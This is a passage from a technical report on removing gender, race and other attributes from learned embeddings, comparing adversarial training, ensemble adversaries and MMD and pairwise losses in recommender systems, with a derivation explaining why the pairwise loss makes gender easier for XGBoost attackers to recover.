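The purpose of the removal determines which result matters more. In an attribute inference attack, an attacker can train on people from the same dataset, so leakage within one dataset is already a privacy risk. Someone who wants to know whether a deployed model will treat men and women differently needs evidence from new data, which Elazar and Goldberg did not provide for gender and age. Barrett and colleagues call their results "orthogonal" to Elazar and Goldberg's main claim that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute.

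### Several adversaries at once

The idea behind an ensemble is that different adversaries may detect different traces of the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg added up the adversaries' losses, so five adversaries could push the encoder up to five times as hard as one. Five identical adversaries would have had the same effect as setting λ = 5, which ruined the sentiment task. The five-adversary model did learn that task, so its adversaries probably pushed the encoder in partly different directions.

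*Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) separated the number of adversaries from their combined weight by averaging their losses. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the dataset, the answer can often be predicted from the second sentence alone, because people who wrote contradictions tended to use words such as "no" and "never". The adversaries tried to predict the answer from the representation of that sentence alone. The target is a dataset flaw rather than a protected attribute, but the removal works in the same way.

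After training, the team froze the encoder, trained 20 new attackers and recorded the best accuracy. Always choosing the most common answer gives 34%.

| Adversaries in training | 256-number representation | 512 numbers | 1,024 numbers | 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| One | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Five | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Ten | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
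| Twenty | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

Bias was harder to remove from larger representations, which benefited from more adversaries. Ten repetitions of each setup confirmed that five adversaries worked better than one for every size except 256. With one adversary, weights high enough to remove much of the bias sharply reduced accuracy on the main task, but with 20 adversaries even the highest weights did not. The best result in the table is still well above 34%.

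The attackers and adversaries in the table are all linear. When Stacey and colleagues trained a 2,048-number representation against ten linear adversaries, a linear attacker reached 56% accuracy and a neural network attacker 66%. Replacing the adversaries with neural networks lowered the neural network attacker's accuracy to 62% but raised the linear attacker's to 61%. Ideally trained neural network adversaries should have lowered both, because they can represent more rules than linear classifiers can. Stacey and colleagues suggest that neural network adversaries may need larger ensembles.

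Adversaries that differ only in their random starting weights may also end up learning much the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a loss to keep them apart. For each pair of adversaries it measures the overlap between their hidden layers,

‖Hᵢᵀ Hⱼ‖²,

where Hᵢ holds the outputs of adversary i's hidden layer for a batch of tweets. The squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries in the product. It is zero when every hidden unit of one adversary is orthogonal to every hidden unit of the other across the batch, and it grows as they come to respond to the same tweets.

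They tested this by predicting the sentiment of tweets, using training data in which sentiment was correlated with race. DeepMoji, the emoji model described earlier, supplied fixed sentence vectors, and only two layers on top were trainable. The "gap" below is the difference between the races, in percentage points, in the share of positive tweets that the model classified correctly. The hidden-layer figures come from a linear attacker.

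| Training | Gap between races | Race leakage from hidden layer | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 31.8 | 85.6% | 71.6% |
| One adversary | 13.0 | 84.3% | 74.3% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 12.0 | 85.3% | 74.1% |
| Diverse ensemble | 8.4 | 84.5% | 74.5% |

The diverse ensemble made the decisions fairer and the training steadier, but race was still as easy to recover from the hidden layer as with the single adversary. Han and colleagues attribute this leakage partly to the fixed encoder and conclude that hiding race requires adversarial training to adjust the pretrained model too. Using more than three adversaries added little. Weights of about 16 or more made the decisions less fair again.

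Results from 2026 do not show that larger ensembles or higher weights have solved the problem. *TEMPER* (2026) retested a face-recognition method that trains against several adversaries and periodically restarts them. This method is also called PASS but is unrelated to the one above. The retest used three adversaries for gender and two for ethnicity, with weights from 0 to 100. At every setting that left the embeddings usable, the strongest attacker still recovered gender more than 90% of the time and ethnicity, with four groups, more than 70%. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of speech systems, says adversarial training can be unstable and sensitive to the adversary's capacity, and that removal is often incomplete. It cites Elazar and Goldberg for the last point, so that point is not separate evidence.

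A weak attacker can also make an adversarial method look better than it is. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) compares ways of hiding attributes in images encoded for transmission. One is Roy and Boddeti's objective, which is meant to make the adversary's predictions uncertain. On photographs of celebrities, its leakage score was 0.552, against 0.564 with no removal. A larger attacker trained for ten times as long raised the scores to 0.571 and 0.572, leaving almost no difference.

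### When the encoder benefits from keeping the attribute

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, give a reason why adversarial training can fail even when the task and attribute are easy to separate. They consider a fixed representation in which some dimensions carry information only about the task and others only about the attribute. A linear layer combines these dimensions, and its output goes to a linear task classifier and a linear adversary. The ideal layer would discard the attribute dimensions. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a layer that keeps them scores better on the training objective.

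A small example shows how. Each person has a number x that is positive for one profession and negative for the other, and a number g that is +1 for men and −1 for women. The layer must output a single number. The upper row shows eight people when the layer outputs x alone, and the lower row shows them when the layer outputs x + ½g.

```
x only:      W -5.0  M -3.0  M -3.0  W -1.0 | M +1.0  W +3.0  W +3.0  M +5.0
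x + g/2:     W -5.5  M -2.5  M -2.5  W -1.5 | M +1.5  W +2.5  W +2.5  M +5.5
```

Both rows separate the professions perfectly at zero. In the lower row, the people closest to zero are 1.5 away instead of 1, so the task classifier has a wider margin. This distance is still 1.34 after shrinking the lower row to give both combinations the same length. The margin grows because the hardest cases are men in the positive profession and women in the negative one, for whom gender points the same way as profession.

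An adversary that cuts the line at one point cannot predict gender more accurately in the lower row than in the upper one, because the eight people are in the same order in both. A cut at zero is 50% accurate in either row. But the lower row contains new information about gender, because men average +0.5 and women −0.5 there, while both groups average zero in the upper row.

An adversary trained with cross-entropy can detect this difference in averages. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions about the hardest cases, the encoder still gains more on the main task than it loses to the adversary. The proof weights the two losses equally and assumes a linear adversary, so it doesn't show whether a higher weight on the adversary's loss or a more capable adversary would change the outcome.

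Their experiments dropped these assumptions and used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on three real datasets, along with simpler word embeddings on an artificial one. They varied the correlation between task and attribute and chose the adversary's weight that removed the attribute best. To measure how much a classifier still relied on the attribute, they looked at examples where the usual correlation fails, such as contradictions without negation words. They compared its accuracy A on these with the accuracy A* of a classifier that had no such correlation to learn from:

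reliance = |1 − A/A*|.

On a dataset of sentence pairs, where the attribute was the presence of negation words, adversarial training reduced the classifier's reliance on the attribute but left it well above zero. On two sets of tweets, with gender and race as the attributes, adversarial training did not significantly reduce this reliance. In another test on the sentence pairs, it made a classifier that had not relied on negation words start relying on them.

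Kumar and colleagues also object to Elazar and Goldberg's use of leakage as the test of failure, because a representation can contain an attribute that the task classifier ignores. The objection applies to fairness but not to privacy, where any leakage is a failure.

The same paper shows how removal can destroy performance on the main task. Null-space projection repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and deletes the direction it uses. If gender and profession are correlated, the gender classifier may also use profession to widen its margin, even when gender alone would give perfect accuracy. Deleting its direction then deletes some of the information about profession. Kumar and colleagues applied this method to models whose task classifier did not rely on the attribute, so an ideal removal would have changed nothing. On the sentence pairs, task accuracy fell to chance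 at every nonzero level of correlation they tried. They demonstrated this complete loss for null-space projection, but not for adversarial training.

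## What happened when embeddings of different groups were pulled directly together?

Adversarial training can hide only the information its adversary detects. Another approach replaces the adversary with a loss that directly measures how far apart the groups' embeddings are. Li and colleagues tried two of these distinguishability losses on the film and music recommenders described earlier. With either loss, a neural network attacker predicted users' gender no better than chance. Against XGBoost, an attacker built from decision trees, one loss worked equally well, but the other raised the attacker's average accuracy from 67% to 99%.

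The team edited the embeddings after training, using each user's gender but no ratings or listening records. The removal minimises

distinguishability loss + α Σᵢ ‖θᵢ − θᵢ*‖²,

where θᵢ is the embedding of user i, θᵢ* is its original value, and ‖θᵢ − θᵢ*‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all 16 numbers. A large α protects the embeddings and weakens the removal, so α works in the opposite direction to λ in adversarial training.

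The second term, the penalty described earlier for moving the embeddings, protects the recommendations only roughly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, added random noise to a recommender's user embeddings 300 times and compared the top-ten lists before and after. The correlation between penalty size and list similarity was −0.26, whereas a reliable penalty would have given a value near −1.

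### The pairwise loss

The pairwise loss adds up the squared distances between all users of different genders:

Σ ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖², over every woman i and every man j.

Li and colleagues start from the principle that the more two users' attributes differ, the more alike their embeddings should be. Their general formula weights each pair of users by how much their attributes differ. With two genders, the weight is 1 for a woman and a man and 0 for two women or two men. In a later survey, Li and colleagues say the loss also pushes users of the same gender apart, but those pairs have zero weight in the published formula.

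The smaller film dataset has 273 women and 670 men, so the sum has 182,910 terms, one for each woman-man pair. Each gradient step moves every woman's embedding toward the men's embeddings, and vice versa.

Embeddings can hide gender and still differ from user to user. Suppose each user's embedding is a single number, −1 for half of each group and +1 for the other half. No attacker can tell the groups apart, yet the average squared distance between a woman and a man is 2. That average reaches zero only when every user has the same embedding.

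### The distribution loss

The distribution loss treats the women's embeddings as one distribution and the men's as another, and measures the distance between the two. Li and colleagues use a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference that any function f in a certain set can show between the averages of two distributions P and Q:

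MMD(P, Q) = max [E f(X) − E f(Y)],

where X is a random draw from P and Y a random draw from Q. The set (technically, the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space) limits how sharply f can vary. An adversary also looks for a function that separates the groups, but it has to learn that function by gradient descent. For MMD, a formula gives the answer without any training:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

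X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from the same two distributions. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two embeddings are. Chen and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows well beyond σ. MMD² therefore compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between the groups. If the two distributions are identical, these averages are equal and the result is zero. As *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes, the reverse also holds for kernels known as characteristic, which include the Gaussian: the distance is zero only if the distributions are identical.

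MMD can detect differences that a comparison of averages misses. In the earlier example, group A was split between −1 and +1 and group B between −3 and +3, so both averaged zero. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.57 within A, 0.50 within B and 0.07 between them, so MMD² is 0.93. If both groups were split between −1 and +1, MMD² would be zero and nothing would pull the embeddings any closer together.

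The result depends heavily on σ. With σ = 10, all four positions count as nearly the same, and MMD² for groups A and B drops from 0.93 to 0.004. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes the median distance between all pairs of samples as a common choice for σ. Li and colleagues do not include σ in the settings they list for their experiments.

### The argument from H-divergence

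Li and colleagues justify the distribution loss with a theorem from domain adaptation, the field that also produced the gradient-reversal layer. The theorem uses a measure called H-divergence. For a set H of classifiers η that answer 0 or 1, the H-divergence between two groups is

d_H = 2 max |P(η(h) = 1 | z = 1) − P(η(h) = 1 | z = 0)|,

where the maximum is over all classifiers in H. It is 0 if every classifier in H answers 1 equally often for both groups, and 2 if some classifier separates the groups perfectly. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* explains how to estimate it by training a classifier to tell the groups apart. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε).

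The theorem, by Ben-David and colleagues, bounds the error of a classifier trained in one domain and used in another. Its error in the new domain is at most its error in the old one, plus the H-divergence between the domains, plus further terms. Those terms shrink as the amount of data grows, except for one that depends on how well the best single classifier could do in both domains.

Li and colleagues treat the two genders as the domains and the recommendation loss as the error. The divergence between women's and men's embeddings then limits the gap in recommendation loss between the two groups. Li and colleagues also argue that the two distributions should have similar shapes, because the recommender learned all the embeddings together without gender labels. If so, the distributions differ mainly in position, and a distance such as MMD can substitute for the H-divergence.

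This argument concerns the quality of recommendations for each group, so it supports the loss as a fairness measure. The argument for privacy comes more directly from the definition of H-divergence. When the groups are the same size, the best classifier in H has an accuracy of ½ + d_H/4, so if the divergence is zero, no attacker in H can do better than chance.

Neither argument fully applies to MMD. For groups A and B, MMD² can be 0.93 or 0.004 depending on σ, while the H-divergence is 2 whenever H includes decision trees with two cuts. A low MMD therefore doesn't guarantee that attackers will fail.

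### Testing the two losses

Li and colleagues trained two recommenders on each of three datasets. MovieLens 100K has 943 users and 100,000 film ratings, MovieLens 1M has 6,040 users and a million ratings, and LFM-2B has 19,972 users and 2.8 million records of music listening. The first recommender, neural matrix factorization (NMF), feeds the embeddings of a user and an item through a neural network. The second, LightGCN, combines each user's embedding with the embeddings of the items that user chose and of other users who chose the same items.

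The attackers were a small neural network and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. According to the paper, both were trained on 10% of the users and tested on the rest. The table gives their AUC.

| Dataset and recommender | Network, before | Network, pairwise | Network, distribution | XGBoost, before | XGBoost, pairwise | XGBoost, distribution |
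|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, NMF | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| MovieLens 1M, NMF | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| LFM-2B, NMF | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MovieLens 100K, LightGCN | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| MovieLens 1M, LightGCN | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| LFM-2B, LightGCN | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

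The distribution loss brought both attackers close to chance in every case. The pairwise loss did slightly better against the network but backfired against XGBoost on every dataset and with both recommenders. Testing with the network alone would have made the pairwise loss look like the better of the two.

For comparison, Li and colleagues also trained the recommenders adversarially. With NMF, the network's accuracy was then between 49% and 52%, but XGBoost's was still 58% to 61%.

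The test sets seem to have been much smaller than the paper implies. For NMF on MovieLens 100K, the accuracies before and after both removals are all multiples of 1/110, such as 53/110 and 109/110. They probably come from a single test on 110 users rather than the average of ten runs that the paper describes. With 110 users, an attacker that guesses can easily score from 41% to 59%, so the small differences among the results near 0.5 mean little. The backfire, in which XGBoost got 109 of the 110 right, is far outside that range.

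### The cost in recommendation quality

Li and colleagues measured recommendation quality with the hit rate at 10 and normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). The hit rate at 10 is usually the share of users whose held-out item appears among their top ten recommendations. NDCG also gives more weight to items placed higher on the list.

With the pairwise loss, NDCG at 10 fell by 3% to 5% for LightGCN. For NMF, it fell by 3% on MovieLens 100K, 12% on MovieLens 1M and 40% on LFM-2B. The distribution loss changed NMF's NDCG at 10 by less than 1% on all three datasets.

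The averages in the paper's text do not match its table. The text gives an average NDCG drop of 5.3% for the pairwise loss, but the drops in the table average about 11%. The text also says that the distribution loss raised NDCG by 6.3% on average, and suggests that removing gender may have reduced discrimination in the recommendations. But for NMF, the table shows changes between −0.8% and +1.4%, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

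The hit rates are also odd. For NMF on MovieLens 100K, the hit rate before removal is 0.61 for the top five and 0.45 for the top ten, which is impossible under the usual definition because the top ten includes the top five. The reported figure must be something else, perhaps the number of hits divided by the length of the list. Comparisons between methods in the same column may still be valid, but the values are hard to interpret.

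If all users had the same embedding, the recommender would give everyone the same list. A list of popular films would still contain many that people went on to watch, so a moderate loss of quality does not mean that the embeddings remained mostly intact.

### Needle-shaped distributions

To find out why the pairwise loss backfired, Li and colleagues plotted histograms of each of the 16 numbers in the LightGCN embeddings, separately for women and men. After the distribution loss, the histograms for the two genders overlapped more than before and kept roughly their original shapes. After the pairwise loss, each histogram had shrunk to a narrow spike. They call these distributions "needle-shaped" and conclude that the loss was so tight that it collapsed the embeddings to their original mean. They give the same reason for the drop in recommendation quality.

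They suggest that the network had trouble telling the two needles apart, while XGBoost could overfit the mean in its training set and then recognise the needles in the test set. "Overfit" is misleading here, because an overfitted rule fails on users outside the training set, and XGBoost correctly classified 98% to 100% of those users. The needles must therefore have differed in some consistent way, such as a slight offset, which a tree can detect with a cut in the right place.

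A second plot supports this reading. It shows LightGCN's user embeddings on MovieLens 1M, reduced to two dimensions, with each user coloured by predicted gender. After the pairwise loss was applied, XGBoost's predictions looked almost identical to the true genders, while the network put nearly everyone in one class.

The two losses were not equally strong in the experiment. Li and colleagues set α to 0.0001 for both, but the pairwise loss is a sum over at least 182,910 pairs, while MMD² with a Gaussian kernel can never exceed 2. As the formulas are written, the penalty for moving the embeddings had almost no influence on the pairwise removal. That removal also ran for 5,000 passes through the data, compared with 1,000 for the distribution loss. Li and colleagues varied α and found that the pairwise results hardly changed, as one would expect if the penalty was far too small throughout. The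 results show that the pairwise loss backfires at this strength, but not what a much weaker version would do.

### The reproduction

In 2025, Li and colleagues published their code and new results. The AUCs in the two papers are not comparable, for the reason given earlier. The 2023 paper also seems to have flipped AUCs below 0.5, since it reports an accuracy of 0.38 and an AUC of 0.62 for one XGBoost attacker. The table therefore compares accuracies, with the 2023 figure first in each cell.

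| Dataset and recommender | Network, pairwise | XGBoost, pairwise | Network, distribution | XGBoost, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, NMF | 48%, 50% | 99%, 99% | 52%, 45% | 51%, 38% |
| MovieLens 1M, NMF | 47%, 60% | 98%, 100% | 48%, 42% | 50%, 48% |
| LFM-2B, NMF | 52%, 64% | 100%, 80% | 53%, 56% | 51%, 55% |
| MovieLens 100K, LightGCN | 44%, 57% | 98%, 98% | 52%, 43% | 50%, 41% |
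| MovieLens 1M, LightGCN | 52%, 66% | 99%, 99% | 52%, 66% | 51%, 57% |
| LFM-2B, LightGCN | 48%, 61% | 100%, 98% | 51%, 46% | 51%, 48% |

Removal backfired again in all six cases. XGBoost's accuracy was 60% to 72% before removal, and its AUC was 0.88 to 1.00 after the pairwise loss was applied.

The pairwise loss was less effective against the network than in 2023. It reduced the network's accuracy to chance only for NMF on MovieLens 100K. For NMF on LFM-2B, the network's accuracy barely changed, from 65% to 64%. That case also had the mildest backfire, with XGBoost at 80%, and the smallest loss of recommendation quality. Its NDCG at 10 fell by 0.6%, compared with 13% to 21% in the remaining cases and 40% in the 2023 paper. All three results would make sense if the removal moved the LFM-2B NMF embeddings less than the others.

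The distribution loss again reduced NDCG only slightly, by 0.2% to 4%, but it did not always hide gender. For LightGCN on MovieLens 1M, the network's accuracy at predicting gender fell only from 72% to 66%, and XGBoost's from 68% to 57%. Chen and colleagues had used the same loss, dataset and recommender, and their network's accuracy after removal was 51%. They had also tested the distribution loss with NMF on MovieLens 1M, against four kinds of tree ensemble trained on 80% of the users. The accuracy of all four fell from 72% to 74% before removal to 49% to 51% afterwards. The reproduction does not discuss why some of its results are worse.

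Adding the distribution loss during training worked more reliably. It brought the network to 43% and XGBoost to 45% for LightGCN on MovieLens 1M, and neither attacker exceeded 53% in any of the six cases. But retraining LightGCN on LFM-2B took 40 hours, while editing its finished embeddings with the same loss took 49 seconds. Adversarial training took 53 hours on the same data and gave uneven protection. For NMF on MovieLens 100K, the network predicted gender better after adversarial training (71%) than with no removal (66%).

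### Scores below chance

Some attackers in the reproduction did much worse than guessing. After the distribution loss was applied to NMF on MovieLens 100K, the XGBoost attacker had an accuracy of 38% and an AUC of 0.36.

A likely cause is that the removal equalizes the groups' averages across all users, including those on whom the attacker is tested. If the women among the attacker's training users still average slightly higher than the men on one number in the embedding, the women among the remaining users must average slightly lower than the men to make the overall averages equal. A rule learned from the training users will then tend to misclassify the test users. The effect should be strongest in small datasets, and the two lowest accuracies come from MovieLens 100K, the smallest of the three.

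If this explanation is correct, an outsider who knew how the removal worked could reverse the attacker's rule and be right 62% of the time.

### Differences in the settings

The two papers differ in several settings, which may explain some of the conflicting results. The 2023 paper gives α as 0.0001, while the default in the published code is 0.000001, a hundred times smaller. A weaker penalty should let the embeddings move further, so this difference alone does not explain why the pairwise loss fooled the network less often.

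The reproduction also tested recommendation quality differently. The 2023 paper held out a tenth of all ratings, while the reproduction held out each user's most recent item and ranked it against 99 others. The reproduction's hit rates are higher for the top ten than for the top five, as they should be.

Later versions of the method do not use the pairwise loss. Chen and colleagues kept only the distribution loss, and *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) minimises an estimate of mutual information instead.

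## Why do the embeddings collapse toward their mean, and why unevenly?

The pairwise loss pulls each user toward the other group's average, with a force proportional to that group's size. Men outnumber women in all three film and music datasets, so the women's embeddings contract more than the men's. Both groups end up clustered around the same point, but the women's embeddings are more tightly packed. An attacker that can measure distance from the centre can therefore tell the groups apart.

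Li and colleagues saw the collapse in their histograms but did not report any difference in contraction between the groups. The derivation below starts from their published formula but is original to this report.

### Where the embeddings come to rest

Suppose group 1 has n₁ members with average embedding m₁, group 2 has n₂ members with average m₂, and N = n₁ + n₂. An asterisk marks a value from before the removal. The formula that Li and colleagues give for their implementation counts each pair twice, once from either side, so the removal minimises

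2 Σ ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖² + α Σ ‖θᵢ − θᵢ*‖²,

where the first sum runs over all pairs of users from different groups and the second over all users. At the minimum, the slope with respect to every embedding is zero. For a member i of group 1, this means

4n₂(θᵢ − m₂) + 2α(θᵢ − θᵢ*) = 0.

The first term comes from adding up θᵢ − θⱼ over everyone in group 2, which gives n₂ times the distance to their average. Solving for θᵢ gives

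θᵢ = (αθᵢ* + 2n₂m₂) / (α + 2n₂).

Each new embedding is a weighted average of the user's old embedding and the other group's mean. Averaging this equation over group 1 and subtracting the result from it removes m₂:

θᵢ − m₁ = α/(α + 2n₂) × (θᵢ* − m₁*).

The spread within group 1, meaning the standard deviation around the group's own mean, therefore shrinks by the factor α/(α + 2n₂). By the same argument, the spread within group 2 shrinks by α/(α + 2n₁). Averaging the zero-slope condition within each group and subtracting one average from the other gives the gap between the means:

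m₁ − m₂ = α/(α + 2N) × (m₁* − m₂*).

Summing the condition over all users shows that the overall mean does not move. The embeddings collapse toward this mean because α is tiny compared with the group sizes, so all three factors are close to zero.

The same kind of problem arises in denoising measurements on networks, where a standard method pulls each point toward its neighbours. *Graph Signal Denoising Using Regularization by Denoising and Its Parameter Estimation* (Kojima, Higashi and Tanaka, 2025) gives the general solution as (I + aL)⁻¹y, where y holds the original values, L is a matrix describing the network's connections, and a sets the strength of the smoothing. For the embeddings, a is 2/α and each user's neighbours are all the users of the other gender. L then has the eigenvalues 0, n₁, n₂ and N, which produce the unchanged mean and the three factors above. Denoising smooths away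 random error, but the differences between users' embeddings include the tastes that the recommender needs.

Unequal contraction can make two groups distinguishable when they weren't before. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with two women at −1 and +1, and four men, two at −1 and two at +1. The embeddings don't distinguish the groups. With α = 4, the women move to −0.33 and +0.33 and the men to −0.5 and +0.5, so the rule "within 0.4 of zero means woman" now classifies everyone correctly.

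### The numbers for MovieLens 100K

With 273 women, 670 men and α = 0.0001, the minimum leaves almost nothing of the original differences:

| Quantity | Factor | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|
| Women's spread | α/(α + 1,340) | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Men's spread | α/(α + 546) | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Gap between the means | α/(α + 1,886) | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The penalty would preserve half of the women's spread only if α were 1,340, more than 13 million times the published value.

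An attacker can rescale the embeddings, so the ratios between these fractions matter more than their size. The gap between the group means shrinks more than either group's spread. It falls to 71% of its former value when measured in women's standard deviations, and to 29% when measured in men's. A linear attacker relies on this gap, so it does worse. If both groups began as Gaussians with the same spread and means one standard deviation apart, the best linear score would have an AUC of 0.76 before the removal and 0.61 afterwards.

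If the women's and men's spreads began equal, the women's ends at 273/670 = 0.41 of the men's, and the men's variance (the square of their spread) is about 6 times the women's. A roughly equal start is plausible, since Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both expect the groups' original distributions to have similar shapes. Neither paper measures the spreads, but the women's would have to begin about 2.5 times as wide as the men's for the two to end equal.

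### Why a variance ratio of 6 is enough

Suppose the gap has vanished, and both groups are Gaussians centred on zero in 16 dimensions. Each of a user's 16 numbers has a variance of 1 for women and r = (670/273)² = 6.02 for men. Let q be the sum of the squares of these numbers, which is the user's squared distance from the centre. The average of q is 16 for women and 96 for men.

The best rule assigns a user to the group whose distribution has the higher density at that point. The women's density is proportional to exp(−q/2) and the men's to r⁻⁸ exp(−q/2r). They are equal at

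q = 16 ln r / (1 − 1/r) = 34.4,

so the rule is to call everyone below 34.4 a woman and everyone above it a man.

For women, q follows a chi-squared distribution with 16 degrees of freedom, which exceeds x with probability

exp(−x/2) × Σ (x/2)ᵏ/k!, for k from 0 to 7.

At x = 34.4 this is 0.005, so the rule misclassifies 0.5% of women. For men, q is 6.02 times such a variable, so a man falls below the threshold when the variable is less than 34.4/6.02 = 5.7. This has probability 0.009, so the rule misclassifies 0.9% of men. With equal numbers of men and women, the rule is right 99.3% of the time, even though the two groups have the same mean.

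With only one number per user and the same variance ratio, the best rule would be right about 70% of the time. Accuracy rises with more dimensions because each further number gives another noisy measurement of how widely the user's group is spread. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018) prove a general version of this in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*. For two Gaussians with the same mean, they take the relative difference in variance along each direction, square it, add up the results and take the square root. This number, capped at 1, measures how distinguishable the two Gaussians are, up to constant factors.

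Real embeddings have more variance in some directions than in others. But the removal shrinks a group's spread by the same factor in every direction, so an attacker could rescale the directions first and reach the same accuracy. The calculation gives the accuracy of the best possible rule, which XGBoost might not find from a limited number of training users.

A weaker removal would also create a difference in spread that reveals gender. With α = 1,340, the women's embeddings keep half of their spread and the men's keep 71%, so the men's variance is twice the women's. The best rule that uses only squared distance from the mean still identifies gender correctly about 84% of the time.

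### Before the minimum

Training may stop long before the embeddings reach the minimum, so the path they take also matters. Under gradient flow (training with infinitely small steps) and with a negligible penalty, the women's spread decays exponentially at the rate 4n₂, the men's at 4n₁ and the gap at 4N. The table shows this decay for MovieLens 100K, with each quantity as a fraction of its starting value. The last column again assumes Gaussians with equal starting spreads and ignores the gap.

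| Men's spread | Women's spread | Gap | Accuracy from squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 99.7% |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ (minimum) | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.3% |

When the men's spread has halved, the women's has already fallen to 0.18, and the ratio between them is more extreme than at the minimum. The ratio grows more extreme until the penalty stops the women's spread from shrinking and the men's begins to catch up. Stopping early would therefore prevent the backfire only if the removal had barely begun.

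Training probably stopped before it reached the exact minimum, where the differences between users would be less than a millionth of their original size. The 32-bit numbers that neural-network software normally uses have about seven significant digits, so rounding would blur much of those differences. But XGBoost's near-perfect scores suggest that the embeddings it received still had measurable differences.

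### What should happen with equal groups

If the groups are the same size, both spreads shrink to α/(α + N) of their original size, so neither group ends up tighter than the other. The gap shrinks to α/(α + 2N) of its original size, which makes it about half as large relative to the spreads as it was before. For the Gaussians that started one standard deviation apart, the AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.64. No attacker can do better, because a flat boundary is the best way to separate two Gaussians of the same shape.

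One could test this directly by applying the pairwise loss to only the 273 women and a random 273 of the men, then attacking the resulting embeddings with XGBoost. If unequal contraction causes the backfire, XGBoost's AUC should fall. Li and colleagues attribute the backfire to overfitting, an explanation that does not involve group sizes and so gives no reason to expect the backfire to disappear.

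The match does not have to be exact. If one group is 1% larger, the variances end up differing by about 2%. An attacker that can use only the variances is then at most 56% accurate, by an upper bound that Devroye and colleagues prove. In a dataset with more women than men, the men's embeddings should end up with the smaller variance.

### How well the explanation fits the experiments

Unequal contraction accounts for the main findings of 2023: the embeddings collapse toward their original mean, changing α makes no difference, and a non-linear attacker can separate two groups with nearly the same average. It also predicts a larger effect where the groups are more unequal in size. Women make up 29% of users in MovieLens 100K, 28% in MovieLens 1M and 22% in LFM-2B, and the predicted variance ratios at the minimum are 6.0, 6.4 and 12.4, respectively. For MovieLens 1M, *Making Users Indistinguishable*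 lists 1,079 women and 4,331 men, which do not add up to the dataset's 6,040 users. The correct number of women must be 1,709, which matches the 28% share that *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) gives.

In the 2023 experiments, XGBoost had its highest AUC on LFM-2B with both recommenders. This is weak support, because all the scores were close to 1 and a larger dataset also gives the attacker more users to learn from.

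The widths of the two groups' distributions would be the most direct evidence. Li and colleagues describe both distributions as needle-shaped but don't compare their widths. Their 2025 reproduction includes the code for the removal and the histograms, so anyone can run it and check whether the women's embeddings have the smaller standard deviation.

It is also unclear how the team carried out the minimisation, because they name stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 but give no batch size. If every step used the full sum over all pairs, the embeddings would not have collapsed. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (Zaika and Shumaylov, 2026) gives the standard rule for a quadratic loss like this one: ordinary gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point when the step size exceeds 2/L, where L is the steepest curvature of the loss. For MovieLens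 100K, L is 4N = 3,772, so the limit is 0.00053. At 0.001, each step would multiply the gap by −2.8 and the women's spread by −1.7, so both would grow without limit.

The team must therefore have used a different procedure, such as training on small batches of users, averaging the loss instead of summing it, or using an optimiser that rescales the gradient. Averaging changes the speed of the contraction but not the ratio between the groups' rates. Random batches also preserve that ratio on average, since a typical batch contains more men than women. Rescaling each gradient, as Adam does, could cancel much of the difference in force. The embeddings would then follow a different path from the one in the table, but the minimum would be the same.

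A more serious problem would arise if the team had equalised the groups before the removal, because the two spreads would then have shrunk equally and the backfire would need another explanation. They say they sampled the men down to the number of women for the histograms. They probably did so for the attacks too, since the 110 test users inferred earlier are a fifth of 546, rounded up. They do not say that they did so for the removal itself.

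The hardest result to explain is that LFM-2B, the most unbalanced dataset, produced the weakest backfire with NMF in the reproduction. Even if the removal barely moved those embeddings, as the earlier comparison suggested, it could produce a backfire of about that size. By the time gradient flow on LFM-2B has reduced the men's spread to 0.90, it has reduced the women's to 0.69. Squared distance alone then identifies gender with 77% accuracy, close to XGBoost's 80%.

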